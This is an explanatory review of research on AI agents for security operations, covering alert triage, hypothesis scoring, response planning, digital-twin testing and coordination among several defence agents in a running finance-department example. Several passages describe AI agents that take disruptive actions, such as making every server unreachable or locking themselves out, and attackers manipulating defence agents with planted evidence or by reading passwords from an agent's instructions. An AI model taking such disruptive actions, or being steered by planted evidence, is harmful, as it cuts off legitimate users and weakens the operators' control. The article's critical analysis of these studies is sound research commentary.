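The confidences sum to 1.47, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations. Roy and Singh describe them as how strongly the alert's details, the change in behaviour and the ATT&CK patterns support each hypothesis. The first two hypotheses could also both be true, since an attacker can use a stolen password and then go after Kerberos tickets. The scores can be used to rank the hypotheses, but 0.74 does not mean a 74% chance of an attack. The scoring also doesn't account for how rare attacks are.

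Dividing each score by 1.47 would make them sum to 1, at about 0.50, 0.35 and 0.14, but this wouldn't help much because the list may not contain the true explanation. The only harmless explanation on the list is a misconfiguration. The activity could also come from a finance analyst who has taken over a colleague's reports, but the agent can't choose that explanation, however likely it is, because it was never generated.

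The graph check makes this worse. AgentSOC looks for a service or task that uses the analyst's account, finds none and rejects the misconfiguration hypothesis. This is a reasonable test, and Roy and Singh count the rejection as eliminating a false lead. But both remaining hypotheses involve an attacker, so AgentSOC then scores responses as if an attack were the only possibility.

Passing the check is also weak evidence about whether the request came from an attacker or the real analyst, because the network route and the file-sharing access would exist in either case. The check is good at ruling out impossible explanations, which is useful because language models do invent impossible attack routes. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) makes a stronger case for such graphs, arguing that nobody can sensibly decide which machine to quarantine without knowing how logins connect it to the others.

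A simple improvement would be to require several harmless explanations before the check begins. In Roy and Singh's test, the language model took 480 milliseconds and the graph check took 8, so a few more rounds would take only seconds in an incident that unfolds over minutes. The model also lists missing context, which could prompt someone to ask the analyst's manager whether the analyst has new duties.

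The test was small, with a synthetic network of 50 nodes and 5,000 login events. The events came from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events*, which covers 58 days on the laboratory's own network. That dataset contains about 1.65 billion events from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers, an average of 5,000 events every 15 seconds.

The full dataset includes labelled attacks by a red team, people the laboratory authorised to act as attackers. Roy and Singh's sample probably contains none of these attacks, because it has only Kerberos logins and the red team's movements used NTLM, a different login protocol, according to *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026). The test therefore shows that the steps run quickly and in sequence, but not how often the top hypothesis is right. It is right in the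 finance story, but Roy and Singh made up the attacker in that story.

### Settling on the first story

An agent can stop investigating too early even when it could have found the right explanation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. For each alert, an agent decided which logs to search, then either closed the alert or passed it to an analyst.

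One study compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest, which made at most three searches and answered in one pass, did best but still wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst wrongly closed 70.2%. Newer models may do better.

Many of them treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct, a method that uses each search result to choose the next search, closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result only means that one search found nothing. In the finance case, an agent might search for earlier alerts about the database server and close the case after finding none, missing the alert about copied passwords because it is filed under the workstation.

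This habit can look like good judgement because most alerts are harmless. When investigations found no records, the five methods together closed 937 alerts correctly and missed 211 attacks.

Asking an agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones. In another, it corrected 25 and overturned 132. In the first method, the agent made 74 of the 95 changes without any new record, so it had mostly reinterpreted the records it already had.

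Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that separates these jobs. One agent decides what to look for and another runs the searches. The first agent must then commit to a verdict and cite its evidence. A challenger sees both, but not the first agent's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A judge then decides the case or sends it back for specific missing evidence. AIDA can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it.

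For the finance account, the first agent might propose that the analyst has new duties. The challenger could ask whether anyone has confirmed that, and whether new duties would explain the copied passwords.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks. It passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods, and nearly all the alerts it passed on were real attacks. The judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones. The system did almost as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on a powerful model.

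The sample was easier to classify than it sounds, though, because two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and neither rule fired on any harmless activity in the sample. A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The study is good evidence of how agents mishandle missing records, but the easy sample makes it weaker evidence that AIDA would cope with a stolen login, where the same alert can come from an attacker or an employee.

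### C-MADF's rival policies

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), which also builds in disagreement, but with reinforcement learning instead of language models.

C-MADF starts by learning a causal model, a map of which measurements on the network influence which others. It first links every pair of measurements in past data, then deletes the link between any two that turn out to be unrelated once it accounts for other measurements. For example, PowerShell use and database traffic might rise together at the end of each month because the finance department runs its reports then. Once C-MADF accounts for the reports, the two may no longer be related. A detector that relied on correlation alone might mistake the joint rise for an attack.

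The causal model then helps determine which of its 18 possible actions the agent can choose in each state of the investigation. The agent can't go from the first alert to containment without collecting evidence in between. Where a causal link is uncertain, the program allows the step but monitors it more closely and may call a person.

Two policies choose among the permitted actions. Zhang and colleagues call them the Blue Team and the Red Team. Both are defenders, although a red team normally plays the attacker. The Blue Team earns rewards mainly for stopping threats, and the Red Team for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence.

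The system measures how much the Blue Team and Red Team disagree. Suppose the Blue Team assigns a probability of 0.7 to isolating the workstation and 0.3 to collecting more evidence, while the Red Team assigns 0.1 and 0.9. Their total variation distance, one of the measures that Zhang and colleagues suggest, is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the disagreement exceeds a set threshold, the system stops and asks a person. It also does so if a second score is too low. That score is a weighted average of how clear the explanation is, how well past experience covers the situation and how confident the system is in its choice.

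Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic recorded from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. They compared C-MADF with three published intrusion detectors, which they tuned on the same data. Each of the last three rows shows C-MADF with one part removed.

| System | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DUGAT-LSTM | 90.5% | 11.2% |
| BiLSTM IDS | 91.5% | 9.7% |
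| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 94.1% | 8.4% |
| C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| Without the cautious Red Team | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| Without the threat-seeking Blue Team | 97.2% | 25.1% |

A fall from 8.4% to 1.8% is a large improvement, and the causal model seems to contribute most of it. The last row is puzzling because removing the policy that looks for threats should make the system more cautious, yet the system detected more attacks and raised far more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues say the result shows that the Blue Team keeps detection sensitive, but the detection rate rose without it. Every reduced version also had more false positives than the three ordinary detectors, so the benefit depends on having all the parts.

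C-MADF's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, was 99.7%, but the published rates imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks. If only 1 case in 1,000 were an attack, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 5% of its alarms would be real, compared with about 1% for the best of the three ordinary detectors. A company that read 99.7% as the chance that an alarm is real would therefore isolate many machines that were not under attack.

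The test also covers only part of the problem, because the system had to classify traffic as an attack or harmless but not work out what the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues say that one laboratory benchmark doesn't show the system is ready for use, and that two policies with the same blind spot may agree on the wrong answer.

### Evidence planted by the attacker

Evidence can be incomplete or misleading by accident, but an attacker who knows that an agent acts by itself may also create evidence to provoke it into shutting down a service the attacker couldn't reach. The finance database would be a good target at the end of the quarter, when taking it offline would harm the company whether the attacker or the agent did it.

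MITRE now treats interference with what defenders can see as a separate attacker goal. According to its *Updates* (2026) for April, MITRE split the old tactic of evading defences into Stealth, which means blending in with normal behaviour, and Defense Impairment, which means breaking security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening.

Planted evidence can mislead an agent that uses Bayes' rule if its hypotheses don't include the attacker's real aim. Suppose an attacker elsewhere on the network can fake alerts about the finance account. The alerts are then about as likely if the attacker has stolen the account as if the attacker only wants the company to disable it. They may be excellent evidence of an attacker somewhere, but they don't help the agent choose between those two explanations. An agent that considers only "stolen account" and "harmless" will conclude that the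 account was stolen.

C-MADF has two defences against this. The causal model can flag records that don't fit together, such as heavy network traffic from a computer where no program is running. If the fake evidence is consistent, the Red Team may still object that the case for a disruptive action is too weak. Both defences rely on the assumption that the attacker controls only some of the computers, leaves at least one trustworthy source of data and can't alter C-MADF itself.

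Zhang and colleagues also prove that manipulation can raise the rate of mistaken disruptive actions by no more than the total variation distance between normal data and altered data. If that distance were 0.10, a rate of 1.8% could rise to 11.8% at most. The proof holds for any decision rule, so it gives no reason to prefer C-MADF, and the limit is high when the attacker can change the data a lot. The researchers leave the effect of sustained tampering with the system's training data for further study.

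Attackers can also manipulate an agent into doing too little. Axelsson warned that a detector that learns what is normal may learn to accept an attacker's activity. An agent that becomes too suspicious of planted evidence may similarly dismiss real alerts as decoys.

The agent should weigh each piece of evidence by how easily the attacker could have produced it. If the attacker may control the finance workstation, its logs should count for less than the database server's record of the account's activity. Phoning the analyst on a known number to ask whether they made the request also helps, because being able to alter the logs doesn't let an attacker change the analyst's answer.

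## How does an agent choose a response nobody scripted?

Suppose someone phones the finance analyst and learns that the analyst never asked for access to the database. The working hypothesis is now a stolen password, and the agent has to choose a response. Recent designs use roughly the same loop, in which the agent lists possible actions, predicts what each would do, ranks them, carries out the best one, checks the result and reverses the action if it was a mistake.

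### The loop, step by step

An agent can choose only from the actions it has listed. AgentSOC, the design by Roy and Singh, builds its list from building blocks such as ending a session, restricting privileges, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and only monitoring. It combines these to suit the incident instead of following a fixed template. An agent with a command line can list many more actions, but some of them don't work.

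The agent then predicts how each action would affect the attacker and everyone else. The prediction depends on what the agent thinks the attacker wants, because a limit on copying records would hinder someone stealing payroll data but not someone changing a bank account number. To rank the actions, the agent has to put these effects on a common scale, usually a score or an estimate of time.

AgentSOC starts with a dry run, logging what it would do without changing anything. It sends responses with a high projected impact to an analyst and can carry out the others itself.

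The agent checks the result by looking for the outcome it predicted. Suppose it isolates the workstation, and ten minutes later the finance account logs in to the database from another computer. The isolation command worked but didn't stop the attacker as predicted, so the agent should reconsider its list of possible responses and perhaps its hypothesis about the attacker.

Some actions are easier to undo than others. Reconnecting an isolated workstation takes seconds, but restarting a server after a shutdown doesn't bring back the evidence in its memory or the work that people lost. An agent that changes a firewall remotely can cut its own connection and be unable to reverse the change. Network engineers often guard against this by making a change revert after a few minutes unless someone confirms it.

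AgentSOC's design also includes monitoring and rollback, but Roy and Singh's dry runs gave it nothing to check or undo.

### How AgentSOC ranks its options

AgentSOC gives each action a score:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Containment is how well the action is expected to stop the attack, and business impact is how much it is expected to disrupt legitimate work. Both range from 0 to 1. Roy and Singh intend the adjustable weights, 0.7 and 0.3, to reflect the organisation's risk tolerance. For isolating the workstation, the score is 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.599.

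The table also gives the scores for a second pair of weights, 0.95 and 0.05, and for an invented action, shutting down the database server.

| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score at 0.7 and 0.3 | Score at 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 | 0.867 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 | 0.783 |
| Shut down the server (invented) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.446 | 0.891 |
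| Monitor only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 | 0.143 |

Isolating the workstation contains more than disabling the account and disrupts less, so it scores higher with any positive weights. The example therefore doesn't test the weights. Monitoring would beat isolation only if business impact were weighted more than five times as heavily as containment, which few organisations would choose.

The ranking depends on the weights when one action contains the attack better but also disrupts more. Shutting down the server ranks third with weights of 0.7 on containment and 0.3 on disruption, but first with 0.95 and 0.05. If the weights sum to 1, it moves to first when the weight on containment passes about 0.92. An organisation that weighted containment heavily during a ransomware scare might find its agent shutting down the finance database at the end of the quarter.

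The ranking is also sensitive to the containment estimates. Isolating one workstation leaves the attacker with the stolen password, so its containment value of 0.92 looks too high if the attacker can log in from somewhere else. If that value were below about 0.78, disabling the account would rank first.

A more serious omission is that the score has no term for the chance that the hypothesis is false. AgentSOC gave the stolen-password hypothesis a confidence of 0.74, but isolating the workstation would score 0.599 even if the confidence were 0.30. The disruption happens whether or not there is an attacker, while the containment is only worth something if there is one. A simple correction is to multiply the containment term by *p*, the probability that the attack is real:

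score = *p* × 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

With Roy and Singh's values, isolating the workstation beats monitoring once *p* is above about 8%. The threshold is about 19% for disabling the account and about 41% for shutting down the server. In the invented base-rate example, the database alert alone gave about 8%, which would barely justify isolating a workstation and be far too low for a server shutdown. The exact thresholds depend on rough impact values, but it seems right that a more disruptive action should need stronger evidence.

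The score also does not include the value of what the agent would learn by waiting. Phoning the analyst takes two minutes and may settle the question, but the closest option on AgentSOC's list is monitoring, which scores worst.

### Simulating the whole recovery

AgentSOC's test rated one action at a time, but a response usually takes several, and a good first step can make a later one harder. For example, wiping the workstation would remove the attacker's tools, but also the evidence of what the attacker copied. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* simulates the rest of the recovery before each step.

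The agent tracks the recovery with six yes-or-no questions: whether the defenders have contained the attack, worked out its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, closed the weakness and restored the service. All six answers start as "no", and the agent aims to turn them to "yes" as quickly as possible.

A language model proposes three possible next actions. For each one, it predicts how the six answers would change and which alerts would follow, then continues action by action until every answer is "yes". It simulates three such recoveries for each proposed action, because its predictions vary, and takes the average cost:

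*Q*(*s*, *a*) = (cost of recovery 1 + cost of recovery 2 + cost of recovery 3) ÷ 3

Here *s* is the current state of the six answers and *a* is the action. The agent chooses the action with the lowest *Q*. If the three recoveries that begin with isolating the workstation take 50, 60 and 70 minutes, *Q* is 60. If those that begin with disabling the account take 40, 80 and 90 minutes, *Q* is 70, so the agent isolates the workstation.

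After acting, the agent compares the actual alerts with the ones it predicted. If they differ a lot, it prompts GPT-5.2, a larger model from OpenAI, to choose a more likely attacker tactic from a set of candidates, then plans again from the current state. In the finance case, the agent might predict that the database alerts will stop once the workstation is offline. If they continue, it should discard the hypothesis that the attacker depends on that workstation.

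The instructions to the model allow an answer in the simulation to change from "no" to "yes" but never back, so the agent can't foresee an attacker escaping containment or a step undoing an earlier one. The agent also compares plans only by how long they take. Although the model has instructions to avoid unnecessary disruption, a plan that stops the finance department from working for an hour ranks above one that takes two hours and disturbs nobody.

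The researchers built the agent on a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, which they trained on 50,000 examples. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, all leading models in 2025, on recorded incidents from four datasets. The agent recovered up to 23% faster than those models, with a similar failure rate.

The 23% gain in speed comes from counting actions, not timing them. Each action counted as one unit of time, an unnecessary action as two, and a plan that never reached recovery as 20. Isolating a workstation therefore counted the same as rebuilding a server, and the 23% mostly reflects how many steps the agent wasted. GPT-5.2 judged which actions were unnecessary, although it had also helped the agent revise its hypotheses. Nobody carried out the actions on a network.

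The researchers also removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered. Performance fell clearly without the training or the simulated recoveries, but only modestly when the agent could not revise its hypotheses. The researchers suspect that revision helped little because the test incidents were short, with most needing about five actions. That is plausible, but it leaves little evidence that revision, the part of the design that responds to surprises, is useful.

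The agent was also much worse at predicting alerts during normal activity than during attacks. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken predictions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.57 for normal activity and between 0.74 and 0.88 for the most common kinds of attack. An agent that predicts normal activity poorly will struggle to notice that its attack hypothesis was wrong from the start.

It is also slow. A five-action plan took an average of 20 minutes to generate on one powerful graphics processor, while the finance attacker reached the database within several minutes of the first alert.

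### Trying the response on a copy of the network

A simulated recovery depends on the language model's assumptions about the network. An agent can get better evidence by running its commands on a digital twin, a working replica of the affected system. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026), assigns an infinite cost to any action that fails to run in the replica, so the agent never chooses it. For actions that do run, the time measured in the replica replaces the model's estimate.

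Gao and colleagues tested the agent on a replica with five servers and three kinds of attack. It fully recovered the system in about 90% of runs, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other leading models stayed below 75%. However, the researchers counted recoveries on the same replica the agent had used to check its commands. A real network always differs somewhat from its copy, so the agent's advantage would probably shrink outside the replica. The recovery times also leave out the time the agent spent planning and testing.

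Testing a command on a replica can show that it works, but not that it addresses the right attack. In a separate test, only about 53% of the model's reports of lateral movement, the tactic suspected in the finance case, were correct. Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, also use the replica to test the agent's hypothesis about the attack. Their agent replays the suspected attack there and compares the resulting traces, including the affected computers, the alerts and the attacker's privileges, with the real ones. If they don't match, the agent revises its hypothesis once before it plans a response. On a network of 33 components, this design recovered the system 18 to 31 percentage points more often than leading general models.

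Replaying a stolen-password attack could show that such an attack would produce the alerts in the finance case. But the agent replays only attacks, so it couldn't rule out a harmless cause of the same alerts.

COHORT, the system by Frydman and colleagues, tests whether a defence stops a known attack without cutting people off. It uses an emulated network in which the firewall, switch and router run the same software as real devices. A trial goes as follows:

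1. Caldera, an automated attack tool from MITRE, attacks the unprotected copy, and COHORT records which steps succeed.
2. Language models propose a defence, write the device commands and correct them up to five times.
3. Caldera repeats exactly the same attack on the protected copy.
4. Two probes test ordinary connections. One contacts another computer on the local network, and the other requests a web page from the internet.
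5. COHORT restores the copy to its original state for the next trial.

The effect of a defence is the share of attack steps that succeed before it minus the share that succeed after it. If all six steps of an attack worked at first and four still work, the effect is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. Frydman and colleagues call a defence successful if the effect is above zero and both probes get through.

By this measure, 46.7% of COHORT's 583 attempts succeeded, compared with 10.7% when one agent did all the proposing, writing and checking. Each attempt took about two minutes and cost 47 cents. The measure is lenient because an attempt succeeds if it blocks a single step, even if the attacker still gets the data. When COHORT kept each useful defence and added the next, their combined effect stopped improving at about 0.52.

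Measures on the attacked computer, such as tightening permissions or removing tools the attacker used, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts, while filtering traffic at network devices succeeded in only 5.8%. Most of the failed filters had correct commands in the wrong place or order, such as a rule that blocked traffic only after an earlier rule had let it through. An agent trying to block the route from the finance workstation to the database could easily make this mistake, and the rule would look fine to anyone who read it. This is a good reason to replay the attack instead of relying on a review of the commands.

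About 12% of COHORT's attempts broke at least one of the two connections. The probes catch only basic failures, so a finance database that answered network requests but rejected every report would pass both. COHORT also needs an existing emulation of the company's network and a record of the attack to replay, so it is better suited to strengthening a network after an incident than to stopping an attacker within minutes. Its tests used only Linux computers.

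### Defenders against an attacker who reacts

Caldera repeats the same steps whatever the defender does, but real attackers adapt. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) therefore set language-model attackers against language-model defenders in cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attack and defence exercises. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

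The attacker started with little more than an entry point. In the larger exercises, the defender had a description of the whole network, administrator passwords for every machine, access to the monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. It could change firewall rules, end processes, replace passwords, isolate computers and set up decoys. A language model decided which of these actions to take.

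The first experiments ran for 60 minutes on two networks from MHBench, an open testing platform. The researchers placed a file called a flag on each machine and counted how many flags the attacker captured. They also varied where they placed the defenders.

| Network | No defender | One agent on one machine | A separate agent on every machine | One agent with control of all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
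| 6 machines | 6 flags | 4 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 flags | 18 to 21 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |

An agent defending only one machine helped little because the attacker went around it, often through another web server with the same flaw. An agent that controlled every machine kept the attacker out completely. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender on the larger network, the single agent cost $1.31 in model fees, compared with $63 for 30 separate agents.

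The two larger exercises came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government training. In a model of a company network with no defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in just over four hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker needed about 12 hours and took over only 6 machines, but still gained control of the domain, the system that manages everyone's accounts.

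The defender had replaced every domain password, a sensible response to stolen credentials, but had left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools. Those tools had recorded the commands used to set the new passwords. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system and read a new administrator password from the logs. An agent that reset the finance analyst's password by command could expose it in the same way. Checking only that the old password no longer worked would not have revealed the leak.

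The smaller model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes on this network, while Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But the smaller model didn't replace any passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out by turning off password logins on its own machine before installing a key. The attacker again took over 11 machines, so the faster detection didn't change the outcome.

In the other large exercise, which modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took over no machines against either defender. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved this through its own actions. It removed malware left by an earlier intruder, set strict firewall rules during its head start, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The smaller model put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network, but strong passwords and limits on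 login attempts that were already in place kept the attacker out.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that active defenders make attacks much harder, which seems right for these exercises, but the conditions favoured the defenders. The agents knew an attack was coming, so they never had to judge whether an alert was false. Much of their success came from strengthening machines before the attacker reached them, whereas the finance attacker is already inside with a working password. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers accept that this probably made detection look easier than it is. They report only one defended session per model in each of the larger exercises, although they note that the agents behave differently from run to run.

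The defender's broad access was itself a risk. In one development session, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker found the administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get past every protection. The researchers moved the agents to separate machines, but a company would have to protect its defence agent at least as carefully as its most senior administrator.

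The experiments also didn't measure disruption to legitimate users. The defenders on MHBench had instructions that keeping services running was critical. On the 30-machine network, the most successful defenders blocked incoming traffic by default on every machine, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that this left every server unreachable. They counted the result as complete success because the attacker captured no flags, a measure by which switching off all 30 machines would also have scored 100%. They don't report whether customers or staff could still use the servers.

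COHORT's two probes would have caught the worst of this with little effort. A fuller test would simulate staff who log in, run reports and take over one another's work during the attack, and count how many of those tasks the defender interrupted. It would also include sessions with no attacker, since most alerts come from harmless activity.

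## What happens when several defence agents act together?

In the exercises by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one agent controlling 30 machines protected them as well as 30 separate agents did, for about a fiftieth of the cost. But a company may not be able to use a single agent. It may buy its login system, EDR and databases from different suppliers, each with its own agent, and an outside provider is unlikely to let a customer's agent control its servers. Several agents may then respond to the same alert, each with different data and authority.

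### Three ways to coordinate

Suppose three agents protect the finance department: an identity agent that manages accounts, an endpoint agent that manages computers, and a database agent that manages the server.

With a central planner, all three agents report what they observe to the planner, which chooses one hypothesis and tells each agent what to do. It can put the steps in a sensible order, for example by having the endpoint agent isolate the workstation before the identity agent resets the password. But if the planner's hypothesis is wrong, all three agents act on the mistake at the same time. The planner also needs authority over every system, which makes it an attractive target, and the agents receive no instructions if they lose contact with it.

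In a hierarchy of specialists, a controller assigns the incident to a specialist, which chooses the action. The controller may share only a short summary, such as "probable stolen password". This keeps each agent's job small, but the controller can pick the wrong specialist or leave out something important. If the summary omits the analyst's new duties, a stolen-password specialist has little reason to look for them.

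When the agents are peers, nobody is in charge. They send each other messages about what they have seen and done, and each decides what to do on its own system. If one fails, the others can carry on. However, they can undo each other's work. For example, the identity agent might change a program's password, and the endpoint agent might then restore the program from a backup that contains the old password. Peers can also believe forged messages, or repeat one agent's guess until it looks like a fact.

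### Teams that learned by trial and error

Most of the early evidence on teams comes from reinforcement learning. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a small hierarchy of agents to defend a simulated factory network of 13 machines. The agents faced two scripted attackers, both trying to disrupt the server that runs the factory. One attacker knew the layout and went straight for the server, while the other had to explore the network.

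The researchers trained a specialist against each attacker and put a controller above them. After four moves, the controller decided which attacker it was facing and handed over to the matching specialist. One version used a single rule, identifying the attacker as the explorer if it had scanned two different machines in those moves. Another version learned to tell the attackers apart over 15,000 steps of practice.

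A defender in this simulation can only lose points, so a perfect score is 0. Each turn, it loses 0.1 points for every ordinary machine the attacker fully controls and 1 point for every server. It also loses 10 points for disruption of the factory server and 1 point for restoring a machine. Against the attacker who knew the layout, the best specialist scored about −11.5 at its peak, compared with −13.5 for the design that had won an earlier international competition. Telling the agent whether its last action had worked was one of the changes that helped.

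In these scores, each specialist faced the attacker it had trained against, so they show what a hierarchy can gain when the controller chooses correctly. Another weakness is that the design has specialists for only two attackers. An attacker who knew the controller's selection rule could scan two machines to bring in the wrong specialist, then head for the server.

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, funded by the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, compared teams with single agents more directly. In one project, agents defended a simulation of the system that controls a ship's propulsion and chilled water. They could contain an infection, remove it or restore the affected part. Teams did better than single agents, which rarely won. The defenders still won more than 95% of the time when they saw only 75% of the alerts, and they could learn successful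 strategies even when half of their actions failed. Two agents also divided the work without being told to, with one mostly containing infections and the other mostly removing them.

Another project simulated a military convoy in which driverless lorries follow a crewed one. The agents earned points for vehicles that arrived on time with their cargo, not for blocking attacks. They beat agents that acted at random, which is a weak test. The scoring is still a good model for a company, because a finance department cares whether payroll goes out on time, and a count of blocked connections doesn't measure that.

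The teams probably did better partly because each agent had fewer choices to explore by trial and error. A single agent that has to pick one of four actions for each of 10 machines faces 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, while ten agents with one machine each have only four choices apiece. A language model doesn't start from scratch, which may be why one agent could manage 30 machines in the later exercises. The teams' advantage may therefore not carry over to language-model agents.

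Researchers have since moved from simulations towards language-model agents on working networks. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) traces this change through *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and a similar project by the company Dreadnode, both of which gave defenders open-source security tools that follow rules people set. The leading commercial EDR products now also make their own decisions, so a company that adds one defence agent to such a product has two automated defenders.

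### Sharing a network with the EDR

Prinos and Brush tested this combination on a practice network of eight machines with Microsoft Defender XDR, a leading commercial product. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration tester from Horizon3.ai, where both researchers work. They compared two defence agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco.

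In each round, the agent chose protective rules from a catalogue, the test software installed them, and NodeZero attacked. The agent saw the results before choosing again. It could add only two or three new blocking rules per round, because a real company needs weeks to check that a rule won't break anything. Meanwhile, Defender's automated response layer could cut off any user account that it classified as compromised. The agents had no control over this layer, which ran at its default setting of full automation.

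Across 16 attacks, the rules that the agents chose accounted for 1.8% of the recorded blocks for Claude and 0.7% for the Cisco model. Defender's own layer made the rest. In the last pair of trials, Claude installed three rules, and the network recorded 42 blocks over two attacks. The Cisco model installed no protection, but the network recorded 926 blocks in a single attack, so a ranking by total blocks would have put it ahead of Claude.

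Counting each layer's blocks separately avoids that mistake, but it doesn't show how much each layer helped. Defender reports some rule blocks only once an hour for each process, so the agents' share is probably too low. But ordinary Windows processes triggered most of the password-theft rule's blocks, so many of the agents' blocks stopped no attacker. Blocks also differ in value. A rule that stops the attacker from copying one password might prevent hundreds of later attempts, whereas an account that Defender has already cut off can produce another block each time the attacker tries to open a file.

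Defender's behaviour also changed during the experiment. In two attacks two days apart, on the same network and with none of the agents' rules installed, its automated layer made 111 blocks in the first and 991 in the second. Old alerts probably explain part of this, because they raise a machine's risk rating and make Defender respond more aggressively. After the researchers began clearing old alerts between trials, the equivalent counts were 2 and 71. NodeZero also varied its route from one attack to the next. The same agent could look much better if it were tested on a day when Defender was more active.

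A fairer test would run every combination of the two defenders. In this invented example, the figures are the number of machines the attacker takes over:

| | EDR's automated response off | EDR's automated response on |
|---|---|---|
| No defence agent | 8 | 3 |
| Defence agent | 5 | 2 |

The agent saves three machines when it works alone but adds only one to the total when the EDR is also responding. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages these two figures and gives the agent credit for two machines. The EDR saves five machines alone and adds three when the agent is also responding, so it gets credit for four. A company that already has the EDR and is deciding whether to add the agent should look at the one extra machine rather than the average.

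Prinos and Brush similarly recommend reporting both layers side by side and switching parts off to isolate their effects. Since Defender's activity rose ninefold in two days, each combination would need many runs, with the combinations in mixed order. Otherwise, if the EDR changed at the same time as the agent, evaluators could mistake the EDR's effect for the agent's.

Assigning blame is just as difficult. Suppose the EDR wrongly cuts off the finance account, and a second later the identity agent blocks it too. Either action alone would have stopped the analyst from working, so neither system would be found at fault under a test that asks whether the harm would have happened without it. An investigator would need to know what evidence each system had when it acted. Defender doesn't give customers that information for its automated decisions to contain an account.

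### Three tolerable actions that stop payroll

In another version of the finance incident, the analyst has taken over a colleague's payroll work, payday is tomorrow, and nobody has stolen a password. The three agents work as peers. The figures are again invented.

The identity agent and the database agent both receive the alert about the unfamiliar server. With the base rate and likelihood ratio from the earlier example, the odds of an attack are 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%. The identity agent tells the others that it suspects a stolen password. The endpoint agent finds an unfamiliar PowerShell script on the analyst's computer. Such a script is three times as likely to be found in an attack as otherwise, and the endpoint agent replies that it agrees.

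The database agent now has the original alert and two messages. If it treats each message as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, it calculates:

90 × 10 × 10 = 9,000, so the odds are 9,000 to 999, or about 90%

But the identity agent's message only repeats the alert that the database agent already has, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. The endpoint agent's message should count for 3, the value of the script:

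90 × 1 × 3 = 270, so the odds are 270 to 999, or about 21%

The database agent announces its figure of 90%, and the other two adopt it.

The endpoint agent then finds the same script on the payroll manager's computer and wrongly concludes that the attack is spreading. The department always uses this script for payroll, so finding it there should have made the harmless explanation more likely.

The company has three ways to send the payroll file to the bank. The analyst can send it, the payroll manager can send it from another computer, or an automatic job on the database server can send it at five o'clock if nobody else has. Each agent closes one of these routes:

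| Action | Analyst can send | Manager can send | Automatic job can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity agent restricts the analyst's account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Endpoint agent isolates the manager's computer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Database agent changes the automatic job's password | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three actions | No | No | No |

Before acting, each agent checks whether payroll has another route. If all three check at the same moment, each finds two other routes and goes ahead, which leaves payroll with no route. Adding up their estimates of disruption wouldn't reveal the problem either. If each action has an estimated business impact of 0.1, the total is 0.3, but the real impact is much higher because nobody gets paid. The company therefore needs a limit on the agents' combined actions as well as on each agent.

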